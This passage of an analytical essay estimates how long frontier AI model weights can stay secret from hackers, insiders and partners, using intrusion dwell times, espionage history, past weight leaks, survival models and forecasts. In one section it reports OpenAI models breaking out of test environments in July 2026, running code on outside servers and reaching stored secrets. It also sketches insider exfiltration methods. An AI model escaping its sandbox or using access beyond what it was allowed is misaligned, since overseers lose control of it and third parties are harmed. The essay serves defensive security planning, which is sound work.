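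Discoveries also come in clusters. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that Google and the security company CrowdStrike both trace the BRICKSTORM campaign to at least 2022. The intrusions went undetected until 2025, and Google's analysts believe they hit dozens of US organisations. If 24 intrusions had been running at once, each with an independent 0.25% daily chance of discovery, the first should have been found within about 16 days on average. Nobody knows how many were running in the early years, but the years without a discovery suggest that the detection rate was close to zero until investigators knew what to look for. Google then published detection rules and a scanning tool, which raised the chance of discovery for every victim that used them. A developer's chance of finding an intruder may therefore depend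 heavily on whether another victim finds the same group first.

### Intruders nobody finds

Published dwell times leave out intruders who are still inside and those who left without anyone noticing. At the briefing on BRICKSTORM, CISA's Nick Andersen called it "a logical conclusion" that there were more victims the agency had not yet reached.

A small extension of the formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share u of intrusions never comes to light, while the rest follow the constant rate. The proportion discovered by day t is

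(1 − u)(1 − e^(−λt)).

With λ at 0.57% a day and u at 30%, it would take about 220 days for half of all espionage intrusions to be discovered, instead of 122. If u were above 50%, most would never be discovered. No one has measured u, and a low number of discoveries could mean either that there are few spies or that they are very good at hiding. The 0.57% figure is therefore closer to an upper estimate of the average rate at which ordinary firms detect state intruders. A developer with better monitoring might detect them faster, but no public data show that any does.

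### What expired logs hide

A victim that discovers an intrusion may still be unable to establish what happened. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. If an intruder is found on day 393, those logs no longer cover the first 300 days of the intrusion. In many BRICKSTORM cases, the logs of the initial break-in had expired, so investigators could not tell how the intruders got in. Mandiant reported in the 2025 edition that it could not identify the entry point in 34% of the previous year's intrusions, which it took as a sign of gaps in logging and detection.

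Intruders also destroy evidence. In several cases BRICKSTORM's operators had removed the malware before anyone looked, and investigators found it only in old backups. Kutscher describes another suspected state group that edited login records, falsified file dates and ran its malware only in memory on machines that rarely restarted.

These gaps make published dwell times too short, because the count starts from the first evidence investigators can find. They also prevent the victim from ruling out a theft. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. If the intruder could have reached a model's weights during the missing months, an AI developer would have to treat that model as stolen, even if the intruder never found the weights.

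Keeping logs longer is a fairly cheap remedy. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central store immediately, so that an intruder can't erase them on the original machine, and keeping administrative logs from network equipment for at least a year. A year is too short for this threat, because if intrusions were detected at the average rate for BRICKSTORM, about 40% would go unnoticed for longer than that. Since a log of who read the weights is tiny compared with the weights, a developer could reasonably keep it for as long as the model matters.

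### What months of access mean for weights

Dwell times show how long a thief can spend inside a network looking for a way to reach the weights. BRICKSTORM's operators read the mail of developers and system administrators and broke into password vaults, both of which would help in that search. Dwell times don't show how long a thief could read the weights without setting off an alarm, because they measure presence anywhere in the network. A developer probably watches its weight storage more closely than its network equipment.

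Low detection rates also let a spy wait at fairly low risk. Suppose a spy can already copy a developer's current model but knows that a better one is three months away. At the rates above, the developer has a 20% to 40% chance of finding the spy before then. The spy might accept that risk if copying the current model would probably reveal the intrusion. Otherwise, the better plan is to copy the current model now and stay for the next one. Waiting also gives the spy time to learn the developer's routines and hide the copying among legitimate large transfers.

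If the developer finishes a major model every six months, a spy who steals one has about a 35% chance of still being inside when the next is ready, using the rate for espionage cases in general. With BRICKSTORM's rate, the chance is 63% for the next model and 40% for the one after that. These figures overstate the thief's chances because they assume that copying a model adds no risk of discovery. Even so, planners can't assume that a thief will get only one model, because one undetected intrusion could give a rival state a series of them, including unreleased versions.

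Finding an intruder may not end their access. BRICKSTORM's operators typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others in reserve. If a developer cleaned only the device it had found, the same group could steal its next model.

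## How long secrets last against spies, insiders and partners

Employees, contractors, early customers and hosting companies can steal without breaking in, because the owner has already given them a badge, an account or a copy of the file. Governments were catching disloyal insiders long before computer networks existed, so the record of how long insiders go undetected is much older than the record of hacking.

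### How long American spies lasted

The US Defense Department's personnel research centre keeps a database of Americans known to have spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in it. Most gave secrets to a foreign government, but the count also includes leakers, unregistered foreign agents, and people who broke export controls or stole trade secrets.

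| Outcome | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Of the 209 spies, 155 passed something, and three-quarters of those kept spying for at least a year. The 1980s differ because many young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed. About 39% of that decade's spies first approached a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the most likely ones.

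Part of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls "heartening", is probably an artefact of the data. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and someone who began in 1995 and never aroused suspicion isn't in the database. Herbig accepts that there are undoubtedly more undiscovered cases, so the authorities probably stop fewer than 28% of spies in time.

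For model weights, the share of spies stopped before they pass anything matters more than how long spies operate. A spy who sells naval codes has to keep supplying new ones, so the damage grows over the years, but a thief who wants one model needs only one complete delivery. In the most recent group, 72% of spies delivered something at least once.

In the most recent group in Herbig's data, 59% of spies volunteered, and friends or relatives recruited 11 of the other 27. A rule that two employees must approve any access to the weights therefore offers less protection if one can recruit the other.

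### Two spies in counterintelligence

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow from 1979 to 2001, with long pauses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Worst Cases of Espionage in US History* (2023) also includes Larry Wu-tai Chin, who spied on the United States for three decades. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Hanssen and Ames both worked in counterintelligence, so they knew how their colleagues looked for spies.

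The CIA knew something was wrong long before 1994, because its agents in the Soviet Union began to disappear soon after Ames made contact with the KGB. It started looking for the cause in 1986, and Ames passed two lie-detector tests during the search. The FBI identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from Moscow's file on him.

An AI developer would have less evidence of a leak than the CIA did. The CIA knew it had one because it lost agents, whereas a stolen copy of a model could run in a foreign data centre without any effect the developer would notice. A company also has no informants in a rival intelligence service, so it would depend on its government to have them and to pass on any warning.

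### The Manhattan Project

The Soviet theft of atomic bomb secrets during the Second World War is the best-known case of a state stealing a closely guarded technology. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist working on Britain's bomb research, first passed information to Soviet military intelligence in August 1941, a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. He joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944, and in June 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, about six weeks before its first test. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, separately passed material from the same laboratory, so Soviet scientists could check the accounts against each other.

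The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Others think the saving was smaller, because uranium supply and reactor construction set the pace, and because Soviet scientists repeated much of the work to make sure the stolen information was genuine.

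Finding the spies took even longer than building the bomb. American codebreakers working through old Soviet cables found evidence against Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after his first delivery. The FBI suspected Hall but never charged him, and the public learned of his role only in the 1990s. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019.

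The two or three years that spying saved the Soviet Union are a poor guide to how much time stolen weights would save. Even with the design, the Soviets needed four years to make the plutonium and build the weapon. Weights are much closer to a finished product, since a thief who already has the chips can start using the model almost at once.

### Grimes's model of a shared secret

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a formula for how long a secret lasts when many people share it. Let N(s) be the number of people who know the secret at time s, and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. In its corrected form, the probability that the secret has come out by year t is

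L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person talks in a year, and the formula uses it as a hazard rate. The original version multiplied the latest rate by the whole elapsed time, so the probability that the secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which makes no sense. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the multiplication with the integral. If N stays constant, both versions give 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

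Grimes's lowest estimate of p was about four in a million per person per year. He based it on PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed after about six years, and assumed that some 30,000 people could have revealed the programme. Grimes used the model to argue against conspiracy theories. He estimated that a faked Moon landing would have come out in 3.7 years, according to an article that Schneier reproduced in *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*.

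The correction uses a group of 5,000 people and a p of five in a million. The chance of exposure is then about 2.5% a year and 22% over ten years, and it reaches 50% after 28 years. If only 100 people had access to a model's weights, the same p would give a 0.05% chance of exposure a year, and it would take nearly 1,400 years to reach 50%.

No security officer would believe that last figure, because Grimes measured how often participants reveal a secret to the public, usually because they object to it or are careless. A recruited spy tells one buyer and has good reason to hide the leak from the public. Most Americans first heard of the Manhattan Project when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, so by Grimes's measure its secrecy had largely held, but Soviet intelligence had been reading its results for years.

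Los Alamos gives a rough idea of how much higher the rate of espionage can be. Four known spies among, say, 5,000 people over two and a half years is about three per 10,000 people per year, some 80 times Grimes's lowest rate. At that rate, a group of 100 people with access to weights would have a 3% chance each year of at least one becoming a spy, and a group of 1,000 would have about a 27% chance. Recruitment was probably unusually easy at Los Alamos, because the Soviet Union was then a wartime ally with admirers among Western scientists. But the true rate may also have been higher, since the calculation counts only spies who were eventually found.

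Grimes's own rate is biased in the other direction, because he could estimate it only from secrets that came out. Including secrets that were kept would lower p. His formula is still useful for showing how risk grows with the number of people who have access, but a planner needs a different p for a developer that foreign services are actively targeting.

### Leaks of AI model weights so far

Four sets of weights are known to have leaked, all of them much faster than Grimes's formula would suggest.

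| Model | Leaked | Who let it out | Time to leak | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Unknown, while access was limited to researchers | Under two weeks from the research release | 4 GB |
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | An outside hacker | Three days from launch | Tens of GB |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Unknown, during the restricted release | One week from the announcement | 236 GB |
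| A Mistral model | January 2024 | A customer's employee | Four months from the end of training | Under 50 GB |

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reportedly appeared on the message board 4chan before its release date, according to the AI Incident Database. This was the least harmful case for the developer, Stability AI, which was about to publish the model anyway. A hacker broke into the code repository of NovelAI, a paid service for writing stories and generating images, and stole its model. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, later asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down copies, and complained that it was the second time the same user had distributed its "model and development code".

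LLaMA also appeared on 4chan, where a user posted a link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The package held four models, the largest with 65 billion weights. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that the leaked Mistral model was quantised. Quantising rounds a model's weights to fewer digits to make the file smaller.

Except in NovelAI's case, nobody had to defeat a security system to leak the weights, because people outside the developer already had the file. Some of them had little reason to keep it private. The times in the table measure how long weights stay secret once a developer hands them out, which the leading closed developers no longer do with their best models. No comparable leak has become public since Mistral's, though an intelligence service that stole weights would not publish them.

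Copies of the weights inside a developer can carry some of the same risk. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working towards SL5, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected them to move the weights entirely into data centres. She also thought that US security clearances took too long for the AI industry, and that strict government-style compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. If she is right, developers will keep relying on many people whom no government has vetted.

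### Linwei Ding and other insiders

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During the same period, he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

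According to the 2024 indictment, Ding got past Google's monitoring by pasting material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. Google discovered the uploads only around the time he left, about nineteen months after the first one.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade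 secrets*). Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The judge's description should worry other developers more than reassure them. A disorganised thief with no proven state help copied files for eleven months at a company with one of the industry's strongest reputations for security, and a trained agent would presumably do better.

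Peter Williams, the general manager of a US defence contractor that made hacking tools, sold components of those tools to a Russian broker despite how much he had to lose. He received 87 months in prison and had to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His seniority gave him access to the tools, and his employer's hacking expertise did not prevent the theft.

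The cases that surfaced at AI developers in 2026 involve information other than weights. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. A hidden microphone can pick up research ideas and passwords spoken aloud, but it can't copy weights. Former employees told reporters they were not surprised by the discovery, and some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

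In March, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Weights would be harder to leak this way, since somebody would probably notice if a software update grew by terabytes.

Developers also worry about people who were loyal when they joined. Constantin reports that Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on its staff. Checks on job applicants might catch a North Korean worker using a false name, but they don't help when someone threatens an employee two years later. At Meta, staff outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

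### Partners who don't know they are helping

A supplier can let a thief in unwittingly. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the weight-security study, describes the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in the company's updates, and about 18,000 organisations installed them. The hackers then singled out more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and ran each of those intrusions manually. Nevo estimates that they had access for about 14 months before being detected.

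For an AI developer, the most sensitive partners are the companies whose data centres run its models. Their staff may have physical access to machines that hold the weights, and the developer also depends on their software suppliers. However strictly a developer vets its own engineers, it has no say over whom a hosting company employs to replace failed drives. No hosting company employee is publicly known to have stolen weights, but a theft arranged by a state would probably not become public.

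### What a thief of weights would need

Someone stealing the weights of a current frontier model has to move far more data than these insiders did. Fuchs could carry a bomb design in his head and on a few sheets of paper. Ding's 2,000 pages, at a generous 100 kilobytes each, come to 200 megabytes, or one ten-thousandth of a two-terabyte weights file. All four leaked sets of weights were also much smaller than two terabytes, and in three cases the developer had deliberately let the file leave its own systems.

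The file's size protects it mainly when a thief has to move it across a monitored network. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized portable drive, and copying them at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. An employee with physical access to an unencrypted copy and a working port could avoid limits on outgoing traffic this way. Few people should have that access at a well-run data centre, and stricter controls on ports and encryption would reduce the number further.

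The thief also needs the architecture and enough skill to run the model, but a recruited engineer could supply both while someone else stole the weights.

An insider may be most useful to a state as a helper to an outside team. Hackers without inside help can spend months learning where the weights are, who can read them and what sets off an alarm. An employee could tell them in an afternoon, and could plug in the equipment they need. Nevo mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer wirelessly. The employee could do all this without accessing the weights, and so without appearing in a log of who had read them.

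Alternatively, an insider with regular access could take the file in pieces. Taking two terabytes over a year means copying about 5.5 gigabytes a day, which is far easier to hide among ordinary work than a single large transfer. In Herbig's most recent group, 71% of the spies who passed anything lasted at least a year. But the developer would probably have a better model by the end of that year, so the thief would be accepting a less valuable copy in return for a lower risk of discovery.

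## Estimating how long model weights stay secret

To estimate how long a model's weights will stay secret, a planner has to combine the risks from hackers, insiders and partners. Survival analysis, which engineers use for machine failures and doctors for patients, offers a simple way to do this. Let the hazard rate λ be the chance per year that someone steals the weights, given that nobody has stolen them yet. If λ is constant, the probability that the weights are still secret after t years is

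S(t) = e^(−λt).

The same formula described how long intruders stay undetected, with discovery in place of theft. The median secrecy time, by which the chance of theft reaches 50%, is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ.

The weights stay secret only if every route to them holds. If the routes are independent, their survival probabilities multiply, which means that their rates add:

λ = λ(hacking) + λ(insiders) + λ(partners).

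How long the weights stay secret depends mostly on the weakest route. If three routes have rates of 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02 successful thefts a year, the total is 0.3 and the median time to theft is 2.3 years. Halving the smallest rate adds about a month to the median, while halving the largest adds more than a year. Each rate is the number of serious attempts a year multiplied by the chance that one succeeds, so six attempts a year with a one in twenty chance each also give 0.3.

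### Three illustrative rates

Nobody has measured any of these rates for an AI developer. The scenarios below are illustrations, based where possible on the figures on break-ins and spies.

| Scenario | Hacking | Insiders | Partners | Total λ | Median secrecy time | Still secret after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 14 years | 95% | 90% |
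| Middle | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 2.3 years | 74% | 55% |
| Fast | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 1 | 8 months | 37% | 14% |

The hacking rate in the slow scenario is based on the publicly known rate of espionage breaches at a very large firm, 3.7% a year, and the assumption that a third of the intruders reach the weights. The middle scenario assumes that only one such breach in six becomes public, which raises the breach rate to 22% a year, and that half of the intruders reach the weights. The fast scenario assumes that a state makes one serious attempt a year, with a 50% chance of success.

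The insider rates are calculated for 100, 300 and 1,000 people with access, using the Los Alamos figure of about three spies per 10,000 people per year and assuming that every spy succeeds in stealing the weights. The figure of 1,000 is realistic for the recent past. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading US developer could interact with the weights in their daily research in late 2024. The partner rates are guesses, because no data exist.

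The slow scenario is hard to believe for a leading developer today, because it assumes that foreign intelligence services are no more interested in a frontier model than in an ordinary large company's files, and that almost all espionage is detected. The fast scenario is also awkward, because if five developers each faced a rate of 1, thieves would be taking about five frontier models a year, yet no such theft has come to light.

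### What the absence of known thefts can show

As of 5 December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model. The security reviews that Faisal describes warn of what could happen if someone stole one, but report no theft.

The nearest case is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and from there reached the company's own systems. The exposed data included a few customers' unfinished model weights, according to a Chinese account by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. The gang mainly wanted access tokens, which it could resell to let others use models at someone else's expense. The breach shows that thieves can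 reach model weights through a partner even when they are looking for something else, although these weights were not those of a closed frontier model.

A record with no thefts still puts a limit on λ. The chance of seeing no theft in T developer-years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives the 95% upper bound:

λ < −ln 0.05 / T ≈ 3 / T.

Five developers over three years make 15 developer-years, so the bound is 3/15, or 0.2 a year. This bound would rule out the middle and fast scenarios and put the median secrecy time above three years, but only if every theft had become public. If only a share v of thefts becomes public, the bound rises to 3 / (vT), where T is the number of developer-years.

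The table shows how much depends on v. Its last three columns give the probability of each scenario for someone who considered all three equally likely before learning that 15 developer-years had passed without a known theft.

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound on λ | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 98% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| One in six | 1.2 | 61% | 33% | 6% |
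| One in fifty | 10 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Probably only a small share of thefts by states become known. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, said that victims never detect most state attacks. He pointed to target lists in leaked NSA records, where most of the organisations have never appeared in public reports of hacking. Recent thefts are also less likely to be known than old ones, since victims take months to find a spy and may take longer to tell anyone. The 15 developer-years therefore provide less evidence than they would if every theft became known immediately.

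The bound is more useful for estimating theft by people who reveal themselves by posting the weights, selling them or demanding a ransom. For public leaks of closed frontier models, v is close to 1 and the limit of 0.2 a year roughly holds. The clean record is some evidence that the leading developers can keep such thieves out, but almost no evidence that they can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

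### What "secure" means as a rate

Security specialists usually express their judgement as a standard for developers to meet. If the standard gives a probability and a period, it implies a hazard rate, λ. One participant in an online discussion of AI safety plans defined "state-proof" security to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Solving e^(−2λ) = 0.9 and e^(−2λ) = 0.8 gives a λ of 0.05 to 0.11 per year, and a median time to theft of 6 to 13 years.

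That standard is demanding because RAND's top class of operation, as Dean summarises it, can involve about 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years of work. Another participant, jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that it wasn't reasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in use against such an effort for two years. Arguing from experience rather than calculation, jbash recalled telling people what their desired level of assurance would require. They would refuse to do it, then usually adopt an inadequate substitute and treat it as equivalent. Jbash expected the same to happen with RAND's requirements for isolated networks and trusted suppliers, and preferred to put the effort into limiting the harm after a theft.

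The industry's record so far is consistent with jbash's prediction, though it doesn't prove that the standard is unreachable. No developer claims to meet the standard, and developers have been slowest to adopt the measures that jbash thought companies would refuse.

A developer that met the standard would be less safe than the standard suggests, because the definition covers only one operation by one state. If three states each mounted such an operation, the combined annual rate of theft would be between 0.16 and 0.33, and the chance of keeping the weights secret for two years would fall to between 51% and 73%.

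Dean's own definition is weaker. *Security Forecast* is a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025. It counts a developer as secure against a class of attacker if the developer has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If an attacker starts again every two months, the theft rate is 0.31 a year, almost the same as in the middle scenario, and the chance that the weights are still secret after two years is 0.95¹², or 54%. Two people could therefore agree that a developer was "secure against states" while assuming theft rates that differ by a factor of three to six.

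### How forecasts of theft have fared

AI 2027 depicts China stealing the leading US developer's best model in early 2027, so nobody can score its central prediction yet. Dean also forecast that the leading US developer would reach weight security equivalent to SL3 by December 2026. The recent reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so this forecast was close but slightly too optimistic.

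Dean drew on polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, and two disagreed. Their agreement doesn't imply a high rate of theft, because the statement covers the whole US industry for five years. If "most likely" means a chance above 50%, the statement requires an industry-wide rate of only about 0.14 a year. Split evenly among five developers, that is about 0.03 each, which is lower than in the slow scenario. A respondent could have agreed and still expected any particular developer to keep a model secret for decades.

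In January 2025, ten participants in another session estimated a 47% chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month. Dwell times for espionage imply only a 16% chance of finding a spy within 30 days, assuming a constant rate of discovery. A theft of several terabytes may be easier to notice than an ordinary intrusion, and a government can also learn of it from its own spies. Dean's scenario is more optimistic than either estimate, since in it Washington does find out within the month.

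The same group gave even odds that 200 top researchers on a US government AI project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after screening. That implies about 0.36% of such researchers are compromised at any one time, more than four times the share of known spies at Los Alamos. If the group was right, the insider rates in the scenarios are too low. However, all these respondents had chosen to attend events about AI security, and people who do so are likely to think the danger is serious.

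Traders on the prediction site Manifold are betting on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta will disclose before 2027 that a proprietary model's weights were stolen in a cyberattack (*Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*). In May 2026 the play-money price implied a 41% chance. With about seven months left, that meant roughly 0.2 announcements per developer per year, which is high given how many thefts would stay hidden. One trader put the chance at about 25%, arguing that a thief would have to succeed and take weights rather than code or documents, and that the victim would have to be willing to say so. Another trader, an automated account, put it at 18%. With less than four weeks to go, no announcement has come. This slightly favours the lower estimates, though an event with a 41% chance fails to happen more often than not.

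An earlier forecast about leaked weights was right but would have been a poor guide to Meta's next restricted release. In May 2022 Meta gave selected researchers access to OPT-175B, a large language model. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) gave a 1% chance that a leak or hack would make its weights public before 2023, and the weights didn't leak. Two months after the question closed, Meta released LLaMA under similar restrictions, and its weights leaked within about a week. Far more people wanted LLaMA than OPT-175B because it was much better for its size.

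The forecasts don't narrow the range much. A planner who needs one number for a developer at about SL3 could reasonably use a hazard rate of 0.3 per year, but 0.1 (a median of seven years) and 1 (a median of eight months) fit the evidence nearly as well.

Uncertainty about the rate also makes long-term secrecy more likely than the average rate would suggest, because the weights may in fact be well protected. Someone who gives each of the three scenarios a one-third chance should average the survival probabilities instead of the rates. This gives a 69% chance of secrecy after one year, 53% after two and 22% after ten. Averaging the rates first gives a λ of 0.45, which would leave only a 1% chance after ten years.

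### Why the rate won't stay constant

A state will try harder to steal a model that can do more for it, and AI is making hacking cheaper. OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, which shows how quickly the threat can change. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

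Stored secrets are typically passwords and keys, which a thief needs to move towards the weights. In September, forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the models had taken any OpenAI weights (Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*). Only 14 people had contributed, and a theft that nobody confirmed by then would not count, but even a small chance is notable because no human in the incident was trying to steal anything.

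When the rate changes over time, the formula becomes

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

If λ starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, the median secrecy time is about two and a half years, compared with about seven years if it stays at 0.1. A planner who measures today's risk accurately but assumes it will stay constant could therefore greatly overestimate how long the weights will stay secret.

For a single model, the rate of theft eventually falls, because thieves lose interest once something better exists. Suppose it starts at 0.3 per year and drops by 63% each year. Its integral over time then never exceeds 0.3, so the chance that anyone ever steals that model is only 26%. If the rate stayed constant, theft of any model would be only a matter of time, but if interest fades quickly enough, most models are never stolen. The claim that theft eventually succeeds is safer when it refers to a developer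 that keeps producing new targets.

### Routes and developers that fail together

Adding up the rates assumes that the routes are independent, but the same intelligence service may be trying all of them. If a developer in the middle scenario eliminated hacking completely, λ would fall from 0.3 to 0.19 under this assumption. A state that still wanted the model would probably put more effort into recruiting employees or attacking suppliers, so the real improvement would be smaller. Operations can also combine routes, as when an employee tells the hackers where to look. Better defenses on either route would help against such an operation, and a planner who counted the operation under both routes would overstate the total rate.

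Developers can also lose models at the same time, because they share cloud providers, chips and software. If five developers each face a theft rate of 0.3 per year and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses a model within a year is 78%. If the only risk were a shared weakness that exposed all five at once, at the same rate, the chance would be 26%, but the thief would get all five models. A government that wants to keep a rival from getting any frontier model should prefer the shared risk, while one that wants some models to remain secret should prefer independent risks.

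### One model's secrecy and a developer's

The basic formula starts the clock when a developer finishes a model and assumes that no thief is in position at that moment. A thief who stays on after stealing the previous model breaks that assumption. Suppose thieves gain access to the weights at a rate of λ a year, and the developer finds and removes them at a rate of μ. In the long run, a thief is inside for a fraction of the time equal to

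λ / (λ + μ).

The median dwell time for espionage implies a removal rate μ of about 2.1 a year, and the average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions implies about 0.93. With λ at 0.3, a thief is inside 13% of the time at the faster rate and 24% at the slower one. A new model therefore has that chance of being exposed on the day the developer finishes it, which lowers its chance of staying secret for a year from 74% to 65% or 56%, respectively. These estimates assume that developers find weight thieves no faster than ordinary firms find spies, which is probably too pessimistic for the best developers.

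How long a developer can keep its model weights secret depends on two rates, but an estimate for a single model usually considers only the first. Better detection protects later models, though not one that has already been stolen.

AI 2027 includes only one theft of weights, which readers have questioned. The defence was that the first theft would prompt the US government to make a second one much harder, and that China, by then only two or three months behind, would gain too little from it to make it worthwhile. This is plausible if the victim learns of the theft promptly. An undetected theft gives nobody a reason to tighten security, and the thief can keep stealing weights with little extra effort.

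### What FlipIt says about removing an intruder

Developers can also remove undetected intruders by changing every password and key and rebuilding servers on a schedule. In *FLIPIT*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2012) studied how often a defender should do this. Three of them worked at RSA, a security company that had suffered a major targeted attack the year before.

FlipIt is a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a network. Each player has a button and takes control by pressing it. A press might represent the defender resetting all passwords or the attacker breaking in again. Neither player can see when the other presses, and each finds out who was in control only by pressing. Every press carries a penalty, and a player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the average penalty per unit of time.

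If the attacker and defender both play at regular intervals and the defender plays more often, each break-in falls at a random point between two resets, so the attacker keeps control for half the interval on average. With a break-ins and d resets a year, the attacker is in control for a fraction a/(2d) of the time. At 0.3 break-ins a year and monthly resets, that is 0.3/24, or about 1.3%, compared with 13% or 24% when the defender waits to detect the intruder.

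A defender who resets often enough can also make attacking pointless. On average, a break-in gives the attacker control for half the time between resets, so it isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that control is worth. If breaking in costs as much as a month of control is worth, resetting more often than every two months should persuade a rational attacker to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make resets as cheap as possible. They suggest virtual machines, which a company can rebuild from a clean image much more easily than it can reinstall a physical server.

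Resetting at regular intervals fails against an attacker who can learn when the last reset happened, because the attacker can break in again immediately afterwards and keep access for nearly the whole interval. Random intervals prevent this. The problem is realistic for stolen passwords, since an attacker can discover a reset by trying to log in, while the defender doesn't learn from a reset whether anyone had the old password.

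All of this applies to an attacker who needs continuing control. Van Dijk and colleagues say their game models such attacks, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Stealing a finished model is a one-time mission. The defender's next move locks the thief out of the network but can't take back the copy.

Monthly resets cut the thief's time inside the system to 1.3% of the year but lower the annual rate of theft only from 0.3 to 0.298. Copying two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, so a reset interrupts the copying only if the break-in occurs in the last four and a half hours of the month, which has a 0.6% chance. The resets also don't make the attacker give up, because a single success yields a whole model instead of half a month of access. Their main benefit is that a thief who took the current model will probably have to break in again to get the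 next one.

A reset brings that benefit only if it removes the intruder, as it always does in FlipIt. A developer facing a group that keeps spare infected devices, as BRICKSTORM's operators did, would have to clean every infected device at the same time.

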